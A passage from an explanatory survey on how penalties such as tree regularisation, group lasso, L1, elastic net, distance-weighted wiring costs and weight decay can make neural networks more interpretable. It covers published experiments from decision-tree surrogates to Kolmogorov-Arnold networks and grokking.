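| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for everything | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

L2 improved accuracy a little and barely shortened the path. A slightly stronger L2 penalty made the network give every point the same label. The regional penalty did much better, but only it used the true divisions between the rectangles. On four public datasets, giving the single-tree method the region labels as an extra input did not improve it. So the regional penalty's gain there probably came from controlling each region separately, and not just from the additional information.

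In 2018, Wu and colleagues reported that strong tree penalties gave stable results, with seven of ten runs on the artificial sequences producing trees of exactly the same structure. In 2019, Wu and colleagues wrote that repeated runs of the original method often led to different solutions, "making tree regularization unreliable", and that the surrogate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. This was partly because the software for growing trees made random choices, so the same network could receive different path lengths. Fixing the random seed cut the surrogate's mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.024. In a separate comparison, training the surrogate on additional mixtures of recent weight vectors reduced the error from 0.069 to 0.015.

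Average fidelity with regional trees was 89% over six datasets, about the same as before. An intensive-care specialist could relate the regional trees to the way he already grouped patients, and suggested a better way to divide them. An HIV specialist compared a tree from the regularised network with one trained directly on the same group of patients, and preferred the first because its tests captured more of the virus's genetics. This is the most direct comparison by a human reader in this line of work, but it involved one person and two trees.

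### When the inputs mean nothing to the reader

A test such as "is the patient older than 64?" is easy to follow because readers know what age means. A test on the brightness of pixel 412 is just as short but explains almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation has to use terms from the reader's own field. These might be patches or recognisable parts for images, and would be words for text.

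In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) tried to get around this for small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The network still received the pixels, but the tree received the average brightness of square boxes of various sizes, so that each test referred to a visible part of the picture. At short to moderate path lengths, the tree penalty gave the best accuracy. Increasing L1 or L2 had little effect until the penalty reached a strength at which the network could only guess and the path length fell to zero. Boxes were enough for centred digits, but the researchers doubted that they would work for more complex photographs, and speech would need different features.

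Long decision paths remain a problem even when the inputs are meaningful. In 2018, Wu and colleagues considered trees with path lengths up to 25 small enough to work through by hand. In 2021, they judged that people might manage an average path length of up to 10, and that anything above 20 would be extremely hard or impossible to understand. The speech experiment failed by the later standard, because the penalty reduced the path length only from 60 to 30 before accuracy suffered too much. They accept that 30 is still not interpretable.

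A penalty on the total number of tests in the tree did worse than a penalty on path length. As λ increased, the networks tended to jump from complicated and accurate to simple and inaccurate, with few solutions in between, and the number of tests was harder for the surrogate to predict. Path length may be a better training target partly because it is easier to learn, regardless of how well it matches human effort.

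None of this is a guarantee. A 2019 preprint of the same article said there was "little guarantee" that a tree both small and faithful exists for a given problem. The journal version added that tree regularisation lacks the theoretical guarantees of L1 and L2, because it relies on the surrogate's predictions.

### The case for trees where people must audit decisions

Wu and colleagues reasonably answer many of these objections by arguing that some decisions need an explanation a person can check from start to finish. They distinguish explaining a prediction from simulating it. A list of important inputs may explain why a patient received a high risk score, but a doctor cannot use it to work out what the score would be if the patient's blood pressure were lower. With a tree, the doctor can change an input and follow the new path to its prediction. The doctor can also compare each test in the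 tree with medical knowledge and notice when a prediction depends on a bias in the data. Zhang and colleagues similarly rank logical rules, including decision trees, as the most explicit type of explanation, above highlighted inputs and example cases.

An obvious alternative is to train a decision tree directly on the data instead of using a network. In most of Wu and colleagues' experiments, these trees were less accurate than tree-regularised networks at the same path length. On a sepsis task in 2021, they also found that trees trained to imitate a regularised network were more accurate at short path lengths than trees trained on the data. This suggests that the penalty could also be used to train a network whose tree then replaces it. The tree would then explain the predictions completely, because it would be the model making them.

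Wu and colleagues prefer to keep both the network and its tree. They regard perfect fidelity as undesirable because a network that always agrees with its tree adds nothing to it. They want the network to handle the difficult cases that a short tree gets wrong. The method's main weakness is that the two can disagree, but users can check for this on each patient and take more care when it happens. Auditors still lose the tree's explanation in the cases where the network changes the decision.

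## Removing nodes: hidden units and named inputs

On the sepsis data, a network with five hidden nodes was more accurate and had shorter trees than one with 100 nodes and a fairly strong tree penalty. Researchers rarely know in advance how many nodes a task needs, but with the group lasso they can start with a large network and remove the surplus during training. The same penalty can remove inputs, which are also nodes. Removing inputs is more promising for a human reader, because an input such as age or blood pressure already has a name.

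### Why the group lasso switches off whole nodes

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the objective. For a node with weight vector w, the two penalties have these gradients:

L2: ∇‖w‖² = 2w

group lasso: ∇‖w‖ = w/‖w‖

The gradient of the L2 penalty on a node's weight vector w has length 2‖w‖, so its pull towards zero weakens as w shrinks. The group lasso gradient has length one for any nonzero w, so its pull stays constant until w reaches zero. It also points along w, so all the node's weights shrink by the same percentage and reach zero together.

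Suppose each unit of length in a node's weight vector lowers the prediction loss by only 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the L2 penalty pulls the length toward zero with a strength of 0.2 times the length, which balances the benefit at a length of 0.25. A larger λ would shorten the vector further, but never to zero. The group lasso pulls with a strength of 0.1 at every length, which exceeds 0.05, so the vector shrinks to zero. The group lasso therefore keeps a node only if each unit of length lowers the loss by more than roughly λ.

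This calculation considers only one set of weights. As shown earlier, an L2 penalty on both layers of a ReLU network can also switch off entire units, because rescaling their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Ochiai and colleagues' speech recogniser used sigmoid nodes, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so the same rescaling would change the network's output.

Ochiai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 nodes, a total of 10,240. They trained it on 62 hours of TED talks to sort short stretches of speech into 3,944 classes of sound. After training with the group lasso, the nodes fell into two separate groups by the length of their weight vectors. The vectors in the lower group were hardly longer than 0.0001, so a cut-off of 0.01 easily separated the groups. With L2, the lengths clustered between 1 and 10, with no gap in which to place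 a cut-off. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of nodes from the L2 network, starting with those with the shortest vectors. They did not retrain any of the networks afterwards.

| Penalty and grouping | Nodes removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group lasso, outgoing weights | 3,161 | 46.2% | 46.2% | 18.7% | 18.8% |
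| Group lasso, incoming weights | 3,368 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| L2, outgoing weights | 3,161 | 45.9% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% |
| L2, incoming weights | 3,368 | 45.9% | 8.2% | 18.6% | 100.0% |

Most of the selection happened in the first five of the 20 passes through the data, and mainly in the third and fourth hidden layers. Networks with 4,096 nodes per layer ended up with a similar shape.

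Ochiai and colleagues did not examine whether anyone could interpret the 7,079 nodes that remained after pruning by outgoing weights. Each hidden layer still had about 1,400 nodes on average, far too many for a person to examine one by one. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the removed nodes contributed almost nothing by the end of training. Deleting them saved computation but did not simplify how the remaining nodes produced the network's outputs.

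### Whether fewer nodes are clearer nodes

A network too large to simulate might still have clearer nodes once the surplus ones are removed. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this idea by changing the width of image classifiers (the number of units in each layer). They distinguished prunable units, which one can delete with little effect on the output, from redundant units, whose activity is a weighted sum of other units' activity. When they doubled a network's width, the number of prunable or redundant units usually more than doubled. Weight decay and two other common regularisation methods changed this pattern only modestly.

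If such units clutter a wide network, units in a thin one should be easier to interpret. To test this, Casper and colleagues generated images to activate individual units as strongly as possible. They did this for eight random units at each of several depths, in thin and wide versions of two architectures. They measured each image's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and treated smoother images as more interpretable.

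The wide ResNet18 had 16 times as many units per layer as the thin one. Their images did not differ significantly in the first three of four blocks, but in the last block the thin network's images had 12% lower total variation. The wide Inception-v3 was four times as wide as the thin one. The thin network's images were significantly smoother at four of the 12 depths tested, and the wide network's were significantly smoother at two. Casper and colleagues conclude that the evidence leans towards thin networks but shows no consistent trend.

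The measure is also weak. A plain grey square has no variation but explains nothing, and the experiment did not test what people saw in the images. It also varied width directly, without a penalty, so it is only indirect evidence about the group lasso. Still, it gives little reason to expect that removing surplus nodes will make the remaining ones easier to interpret.

In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) proposed trimming a network partly to describe its behaviour in terms of minimal "rules". They trained the network until it performed well enough, estimated the relevance of each unit, deleted the least relevant units and repeated the process. A unit's relevance is the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit (Reed and Marks, *Neural Smithing*, 1999). Testing every unit separately would be slow, so Mozer and Smolensky multiplied each unit's output by a gate,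 set to one, and estimated relevance from how quickly the error changes as the gate begins to close.

In the small network from the beginning, suppose the output of 9.8 for (1, 0.5) is correct. Removing h₂ causes an error of 0.2 and removing h₁ an error of 10, so h₂ would be removed first. Relevance measures how much removing a node increases the error, whereas the group lasso penalty depends only on the length of the node's weight vector, and neither measures what the node means. But skeletonization applied to inputs as well as hidden units, and the meaning of an input is usually known.

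### Selecting inputs with a penalty

To remove an input, a penalty has to remove every edge that leaves it. An L1 penalty is poorly suited to this because it acts on each edge separately and can leave some in place. The group lasso can treat the weights on those edges as one vector. In the small network, x₁ has the vector (3, 0.6), of length 3.06, and x₂ has (4, −0.8), of length 4.08.

Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, combine the two penalties on the first layer. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the penalty for one input's weights as

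(1 − α) × sum of absolute weights + α × length of the weight vector

where α lies between 0 and 1. The L1 part can thin out the edges of an input that stays, and the group part can remove the input altogether. At α = 0.5, the penalty for x₁ is 3.33.

Feng and Simon proved that if a sparse network is the best approximation to the truth, the prediction error grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate inputs. Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles the logarithm. This makes the method attractive for genetic data, which can have far more inputs than patients. However, the proof covers only prediction error, and a network can predict well while using some of the wrong inputs.

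Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, give each input j a direct connection to the output, with weight θⱼ, alongside its usual edges into the hidden layers. Training then solves

minimise prediction loss + λ Σ|θⱼ|, subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ|

where Wⱼₖ is the weight from input j to node k in the first hidden layer. If θⱼ reaches zero, the constraint forces all the input's other edges to zero too. The number M controls how far the network may depart from a linear model. If θⱼ is 0.2 and M is 10, no edge from input j can have a weight larger than 2. At M = 0 the hidden layers drop out and only a linear model with an L1 penalty remains, which statisticians call the lasso.

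Training begins with all the inputs and raises λ step by step, producing a series of networks with fewer and fewer inputs. To test the selection, Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real inputs in a dataset of Boston house prices. The network with the lowest test error used 13 inputs, 12 of them real. On protein measurements from mice, about 35 proteins were enough for the best accuracy. A biologist could use such a list to choose which proteins to measure and study further.

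As with decision trees, the result is less useful when the inputs are pixels. One LassoNet model used 220 pixels to distinguish handwritten fives from sixes, although a map of these pixels showed that the bottom left of the six mattered most.

A penalty can also select different inputs for each case. *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes networks that predict early in a course whether a student will succeed. Each input has a gate, and an L1 penalty on the gates reduced the inputs used from 97 to an average of 8.5 per student. Overall accuracy fell from 83.5% to 79.0%, but balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, rose from 65.3% to 71.1%. A teacher would have fewer inputs to consider for each student, but the inputs might differ from one student to the next.

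### When the selection is provably right

A selection method is consistent if the probability that it keeps every relevant input and drops every irrelevant one approaches 100% as the amount of data grows. Even in linear models, the lasso is not always consistent.

Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, where the two inputs vary independently and on the same scale. A third input, x₃, has no effect of its own but a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, so its best linear estimate is 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂. If the model gives x₃ a small weight ε, it can take 0.6ε off each of the other two weights with almost no loss of accuracy. This lowers the L1 penalty by 0.2ε overall, so the lasso includes x₃ however much data there is.

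The irrepresentable condition excludes such cases. For each irrelevant input, it requires a certain sum to lie between −1 and 1. The terms of the sum are the coefficients that best estimate the irrelevant input from the relevant ones, each multiplied by the sign of the relevant input's true weight. Here the sum is 1.2. If the correlations were 0.4, it would be 0.8 and the lasso could drop x₃. If the right answer were x₁ − x₂, the sum would be zero even with correlations of 0.6. The condition is hard to check in practice because doing so requires knowing which inputs are relevant, which is what the researcher wants to find out.

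Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, proved a consistency theorem for neural networks that does not need this condition. Their method runs the group lasso twice. The first run gives each input a provisional weight vector. The second run, called the adaptive group lasso, minimises the prediction loss plus

λ × Σ ‖wⱼ‖ / ‖ŵⱼ‖^γ

where ŵⱼ is the provisional vector of input j and γ is a positive number. An input with a short provisional vector therefore incurs a much higher penalty the second time.

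The linear example shows why this helps. Suppose the first run gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 0.8 and x₃ a weight of 0.1. With γ = 1, the second run penalises each unit of weight on x₁ or x₂ by 1.25 and each unit on x₃ by 10. Moving weight ε to x₃ now reduces the penalty on x₁ and x₂ by 1.5ε but adds a penalty of 10ε on x₃, so the model drops x₃.

Neural networks pose an additional problem, because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden nodes doesn't change the function, and neither does changing the weights that enter a node whose outgoing weights are all zero. Dinh and Ho show that in every network that computes the true function, each relevant input has a weight vector of at least some minimum length. They also show that setting the irrelevant inputs' weights to zero in any such network leaves the function unchanged. The version with zeros has a lower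 group lasso penalty, so with enough data, the first run gives irrelevant inputs very short weight vectors and the second run removes them.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- A network with the chosen architecture generated the data, with random noise added to its output.
- The activation functions are analytic, a strong form of smoothness that includes the sigmoid and tanh but not ReLU.
- The inputs vary continuously and jointly, so none is an exact function of the others. This leaves out yes-or-no inputs, which are common in medical records.
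- The network stays the same size while the data grow, so the theorem does not cover genetic studies with more inputs than patients.
- Training finds the weights with the lowest possible objective, and λ shrinks at a suitable rate as the data grow.

The theorem covers deep feed-forward networks, convolutional networks and many residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. In a slightly earlier paper, *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020), Dinh and Ho proved consistency only for networks with one hidden layer and tanh activations. Unlike the later theorem, that result also required the trained network to be exactly as large as the one that generated the data.

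Dinh and Ho compared the adaptive group lasso with the ordinary version on 100 artificial datasets, each with 5,000 examples and 50 inputs, ten of them relevant. The ordinary version never chose exactly the right inputs, and in 99 runs it kept every relevant input but also some irrelevant ones. The adaptive version chose exactly the right inputs in 63 runs. In the other 37 it chose the wrong set, sometimes dropping relevant inputs, even though the data came from the kind of network the method assumes.

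The theorem guarantees that, with enough data, the network uses the right inputs, but not that anyone can understand how it combines them. In the simulation, the networks had three hidden layers of 20 nodes, so after a perfect selection, the ten remaining inputs could still feed a computation with 1,020 weights, not counting biases. The proof does not narrow down the values of these weights, because it works for any set of weights that computes the true function. Knowing the relevant inputs is still useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a prediction depends on a patient's age, but it does not show whether the risk rises or falls with age, or how the effect depends on the other inputs.

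### What people gain from fewer inputs

A linear model avoids that problem, since each input has a single weight. This makes the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues a favourable test of how much people benefit when a model uses fewer inputs. The two-feature model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment split 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. Four groups each used one of the versions of the model described earlier, and the fifth had no model. Participants practised on 10 apartments and were tested on 12 more. In the groups with a model, participants first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then estimated the actual price.

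People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The eight-feature group also followed the model less closely and made larger errors in their own estimates on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. When users see a model's weights, then, removing inputs can greatly affect how well they can simulate it.

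It did not help them catch the model's mistakes. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. It priced one such apartment, with two bathrooms, at $1.19 million, although the apartment had sold for $649,000. People without a model estimated this price better than people with one. The number of features had no strong effect on how well people caught mistakes, so the researchers used only the two-feature model when they studied the problem further.

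Being able to simulate the model may help explain why people who saw a formula were less likely to correct its mistakes. Participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate, so someone who had correctly worked out the inflated price had a misleading number to start from. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers left out the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still corrected the mistakes less, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect information overload, which fits this result.

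In the first experiment, participants with the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in the model than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they followed it no more closely, and the difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment. In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, both groups moved about equally far from their initial estimates towards the model's prediction.

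### Making only the last layer sparse

For image and language models, selecting a few raw inputs explains little. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left most of the network as it was and simplified only its last step. An ordinary classifier ends with a linear layer that scores each class by adding up weighted features, the activations of the layer below. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, every class uses all 2,048 features. Wong and colleagues replaced this layer with one trained using the elastic net:

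penalty = (1 − α) × ½Σw² + α × Σ|w|

The L1 part removes edges, while the L2 part makes closely related features more likely to be kept or removed together. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy stayed close to the original with only 20 to 30 features per class.

The change also made it more reasonable to explain a class by listing its most heavily weighted features. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy with all the features and then with only the top few.

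| Task | Features kept | Ordinary layer, all | Ordinary layer, top few | Sparse layer, all | Sparse layer, top few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 10 | 61.2% | 29.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5 | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

On the two language tasks, guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Someone who read only the top five features of the ordinary sentiment classifier would learn almost nothing about how it reaches its answers.

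Wong and colleagues then tested the sparse layer with people recruited online. Each task showed five features that the network used to recognise an unnamed class. Each feature was shown with its weight and a generated image that activates it strongly. The annotators chose which of three photographs best matched the class. The correct answer was the photograph to which the network assigned the highest probability for that class, whether or not it belonged to that class. The 2,000 tasks covered 100 classes and both kinds of layer, and five people attempted each one.

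Annotators chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse layer, compared with 35.6% with the ordinary layer, which is barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The sparse layer's advantage remained when the photograph the network scored highest belonged to another class (57.3% against 30.6%), so the annotators were not simply recognising the object.

This is the strongest evidence in this section that an edge penalty can help people predict a network. Both layers received the same features and differed only in their weights, so the penalty must account for the difference in how well people predicted them. It made the network depend on few enough features that five of them were a fair sample. The sparse layer used an average of 39 features per class, compared with 2,048 in the ordinary layer. The penalty did not make any individual feature clearer.

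The result also depended on favourable conditions. The network was trained adversarially, because images generated from the features of standard networks are often hard to make out. Taking the three photographs from well-separated parts of the network's ranking made the choice easier. The 63% success rate comes from a vote among the annotators, weighted by their confidence, so a single person might do worse. Choosing among three photographs is also far easier than stepping through a calculation. The layers that compute the features remained as opaque as before.

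Unlike the apartment formula, the sparse layers did help to expose mistakes. One language model had been retrained so that words for religions and other identities would no longer count as signs of a toxic comment. Its sparse layer showed that these words now counted as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. When Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to toxic comments, the model's prediction changed to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2% of the time with the original last layer, which had given little sign of the problem.

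They also studied errors on ImageNet. For 26% of the misclassifications by the adversarially trained network with a sparse last layer, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. Annotators who looked at 1,330 of these photographs, without knowing the true or predicted class, could often see what had misled the network. In 70.7% of cases, they judged that the feature behind the error matched the photograph, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature.

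The participants in the apartment study had to notice a mistake while making their own estimate. Wong and colleagues were looking for faults and could test each suspicion by changing the input. Sparsity may be more useful for deliberate inspection like this than for everyday decisions, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

### Ratings in newer studies

More recent studies have mostly asked people to rate sparse explanations. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes a method that rewrites a network's representation of an image as a short list of named concepts. Participants saw 20 ImageNet photographs, each with the six most important concepts according to two methods. They rated the new method significantly higher than two alternatives for relevance to the image and for informativeness. The reported advantage does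 not extend to the third question, relevance to the model's prediction, which is the closest of the three to explaining the model. Because the network had classified every photograph correctly, the study could not show whether the concepts help people notice errors.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated features from sparse autoencoders as significantly more interpretable than a language model's own neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, while features from circuits for two tasks averaged 62.3 and 81.5. But raters often described a feature by its topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. So someone can find a feature easy to interpret and still misunderstand what activates it.

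## Removing edges in small networks

In a small enough network, a person can work out what a unit does by listing every case, instead of guessing from ratings or pictures. If a unit has k inputs, each either 0 or 1, a truth table with one row for each of the 2ᵏ input combinations describes it completely. Removing one edge into the unit halves the table, so going from ten inputs to three cuts it from 1,024 rows to 8.

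Suppose a unit turns on when its weighted inputs add up to more than 3, and its inputs A, B and C, each either on or off, have weights of 4, 2 and 2. The unit is on in five of the eight rows of its truth table, the four where A is on and the one where only B and C are on, so its rule is "A, or both B and C". Adding seven more on/off inputs with weights of 0.1 expands the table to 1,024 rows but doesn't change the rule, because the seven add at most 0.7 and the highest total below the threshold was 2. An L1 penalty would tend to remove these seven weak edges first, which would reduce the table to eight rows again.

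Deciding whether to remove the weak edges is harder when their weights are 0.2. If A is off and only one of B and C is on, turning on at least six of the seven weak inputs raises the total to at least 3.2. This happens in 16 of the 1,024 rows, so removing the weak edges leaves a rule that is readable but wrong in those rows.

The number of edges also matters less than how they are distributed among units. Four units with three inputs each have 12 edges and 32 truth-table rows in total. One unit with ten inputs and two units with one input each also have 12 edges, but 1,028 rows. If all the weights are the same size, both networks have the same L1 penalty.

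### Extracting rules from what remains

Researchers were using penalties to extract rules by the early 1990s. Ishikawa and Yamamoto (1994), in *Discovery of Rules and Generalization by Structural Learning of Neural Networks*, wrote that ordinary training makes it extremely hard to discover explicit rules, because the hidden units are difficult to interpret. To leave only a few strong connections, they proposed structural learning with forgetting, which uses an L1-type penalty to shrink every weight at a constant rate unless training on the data keeps restoring it. They applied it to a database of mushrooms and obtained rules that use "and", "or" and "not" to classify the mushrooms as edible or poisonous. If A in the example above were a foul smell, and B and C two weaker warning signs, a mushroom expert could check the rule without knowing about neural networks.

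In *Neural networks approach to rule extraction*, Ishikawa (1995) blamed the difficulty mainly on distributed representations, in which many hidden units each carry part of the information. The seven weak inputs have a similar effect on a small scale. *Structural learning with forgetting* (1996) applied the method to other problems, including classifying irises and predicting time series.

Mushroom data suits truth tables because the recorded properties, such as smell and colour, are categories that convert easily into yes-or-no inputs. A continuous measurement such as petal length needs a cut-off first. Hidden units raise the same difficulty, since an output of 0.5 does not fit any row of the table. The starting weights were also a concern, and Shiratsuchi, Gotanda and colleagues were still studying their influence more than a decade later in *Effects of Initialization on Rule Extraction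 in Structural Learning* (2008).

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) builds the truth table into the method. The network's inputs are concepts, or named properties, and each class has its own first layer. This layer produces a truth table showing how the network used the concepts to predict that class, and the method converts the table into a logical formula. Entropy measures how evenly a class's dependence is spread across the concepts, so low entropy means that the class depends on only a few, which keeps the table short. However, the formula is only as clear as the concepts, which someone has to supply.

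### Charging more for long connections

An ordinary L1 penalty ignores where a node sits in its layer. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every node a position in space and charged more for longer connections, by analogy with the cost of wiring in a brain. They call this brain-inspired modular training. Its penalty on the weights is

Σ length × |w|, where length = A × sideways distance + y*

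Here y* is the gap between layers and A sets how much sideways distance adds to an edge's length. At A = 0, every edge has the same length and the penalty is plain L1. Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y* = 0.1 for learning formulas. An edge between nodes directly in line then has length 0.1, and one that crosses half the width of the layer has length 1.1, so the penalty on the same weight is 11 times as large.

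Every 200 steps, the training program also tries swapping important nodes with others in the same layer, and makes a swap if it lowers the penalty. Swaps do not change what the network computes. Without them, a useful edge can stay long because its node started in the wrong place, and gradual changes to the weights may never fix this.

The method worked well on formulas. One network with four inputs was trained to produce two outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. Training split it into two separate parts, each connected only to the two inputs it needed. Another network learned √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and in one of its layers the only active node closely followed the quantity under the root. A third separated two interlocking crescents of points with six hidden nodes. Liu and colleagues wrote out this network as a formula and showed that deleting any one weight caused errors.

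Accuracy fell only slightly on most tasks, for example from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. The error on the square-root formula rose about tenfold but remained small.

Writing out a network is still not the same as understanding it. In the first network, the part that squares an input computes

−1.33x + 1.84 × silu(1.53x)

where silu(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smoothed version of ReLU. This gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1. A reader who knows that the target is x² can see what the expression is for, but one who doesn't might never guess.

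In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested the method independently on handwritten digits. He compared networks trained with no penalty, with L1 alone, with L1 plus either distance or swaps, and with all three. To find a circuit for detecting closed loops, he showed each network a 3, replaced the value of one node at a time with its value for an 8, and looked for the nodes that brought the output closest to the output for an 8. He did the same with 5 and 6. The full method gave better, sparser circuits, which the search found faster. But an 8 also differs from a 3 in other ways, such as having more ink, so the selected nodes may not be loop detectors.

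*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends distance-weighted penalties to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds ways to find and describe the modules. Liu and colleagues limited their claims to toy problems and left open whether their method works at a larger scale.

### Replacing weights with curves

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network has a learned curve on each edge instead of a weight. Each edge applies its curve to its input, and the nodes only add up the results. A person can plot each curve and may recognise it as a sine or a squaring function.

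*KAN* (2024) adapts the L1 penalty to these networks by defining the size of an edge as the average absolute value of its output. This penalty alone was not enough, because it left many duplicate curves. A second penalty therefore charges for entropy:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is an edge's share of the total size of all the edges in its layer. Two edges of size 1 have the same L1 penalty as one edge of size 2 and one of size 0. But their entropy is 0.69, while that of the second pair is zero, so the entropy penalty favours a single edge over two copies. After training, pruning removes any node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing edge is smaller than 0.01.

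In the main worked example, the network had to learn exp(sin(πx) + y²). It started with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it had 15 edges. The penalties left only one useful hidden node, and pruning cut the network to three edges, whose curves looked like a sine, a square and an exponential. After the user replaced the curves with these functions and trained the remaining constants, the program returned the original formula.

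Other pruned networks computed the answer in less obvious ways. One multiplied two numbers by using the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²), and another divided them by subtracting their logarithms. For the relativistic velocity addition formula, (u + v)/(1 + uv), the researchers' own construction needed five layers, while the pruned networks had only two. The shorter solution turned out to match a known trick in physics, which is to convert each velocity into a quantity called rapidity, add the rapidities and convert back. A physicist might be delighted by this network, but someone who had never heard of rapidity might find the longer construction easier to follow. *KAN* acknowledges that the smaller networks "may make interpretability subtle", since they compress information more than people find comfortable.

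The results also depend on the random starting weights, and with some of them the pruned network was larger than necessary. When the curves were too coarse, the network tended to combine several edges where one would otherwise have been enough, which made it harder to interpret.

The best-known scientific test was to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that mathematicians use to tell knots apart, from 17 other properties. Researchers at DeepMind had reached 78.0% accuracy with an ordinary network of about 300,000 parameters (trainable numbers). A Kolmogorov-Arnold network with one hidden node and about 200 parameters reached 81.6%. But *KAN* also reports an unpublished result from another group, in which an ordinary network with only 60 parameters reached 80%, so curves on the edges were not essential for a small and accurate model.

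The Kolmogorov-Arnold network depended mostly on the real part of one geometric quantity, whereas DeepMind had identified the imaginary part as the most important input. Someone who understands a small network may still not know how a larger one solves the same task.

Later studies support the basic approach but have not settled on a penalty. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (CKANs)* (2025) uses the same two penalties, reports sparse and very accurate models of how materials behave, and describes how to turn the remaining curves into formulas. *KAN-SR* (2025) found that its networks were often larger than the formulas required, and added penalties to make each part use fewer inputs. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) surveys many alternatives, some of which apply L1 directly to the parameters. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025)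 argues that extra capacity lets these networks represent more functions but makes them harder to interpret, as it does in ordinary networks, and proposes a learned gate on each edge.

### Weight decay and clock arithmetic

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to do such sums and then worked out its algorithm. It turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with trigonometric identities. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, and

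cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° cos 150° − sin 270° sin 150° = 0.5

The matching identity for the sine gives 0.87. Together, the cosine and sine identify the angle 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. On a clock with 113 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, so the network adds up scores from several clocks that run at different speeds.

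Weight decay rarely removes edges, but it helped here by leading the networks to learn a general algorithm that could be interpreted. These networks first memorise their training examples, and much later they abruptly begin to get new sums right, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other regulariser, and that weaker decay made the delay much longer.

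*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests why weight decay can favour a general algorithm over memorisation. A network that memorises has to store more as the number of examples grows, while the general algorithm stays the same. On a large dataset, the general algorithm can therefore produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay strengthens it at the expense of memorisation. On a small dataset, memorising may need smaller weights than the general algorithm. If this account is right, weight decay favours whichever solution needs the smallest weights for the available data, whether or not people find it easy to understand.

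Other work broadly confirms that weight decay affects when networks generalise. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicted that halving the decay would double the time a network takes to generalise. Networks with very weak decay generalised sooner than predicted, perhaps because the training procedure itself acts as a mild regulariser. Very strong decay disrupted training. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that stronger decay speeds up grokking on a different kind of task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) explains how a simplified transformer learns modular addition through two simple phenomena, but says that more work is needed to explain their origin.

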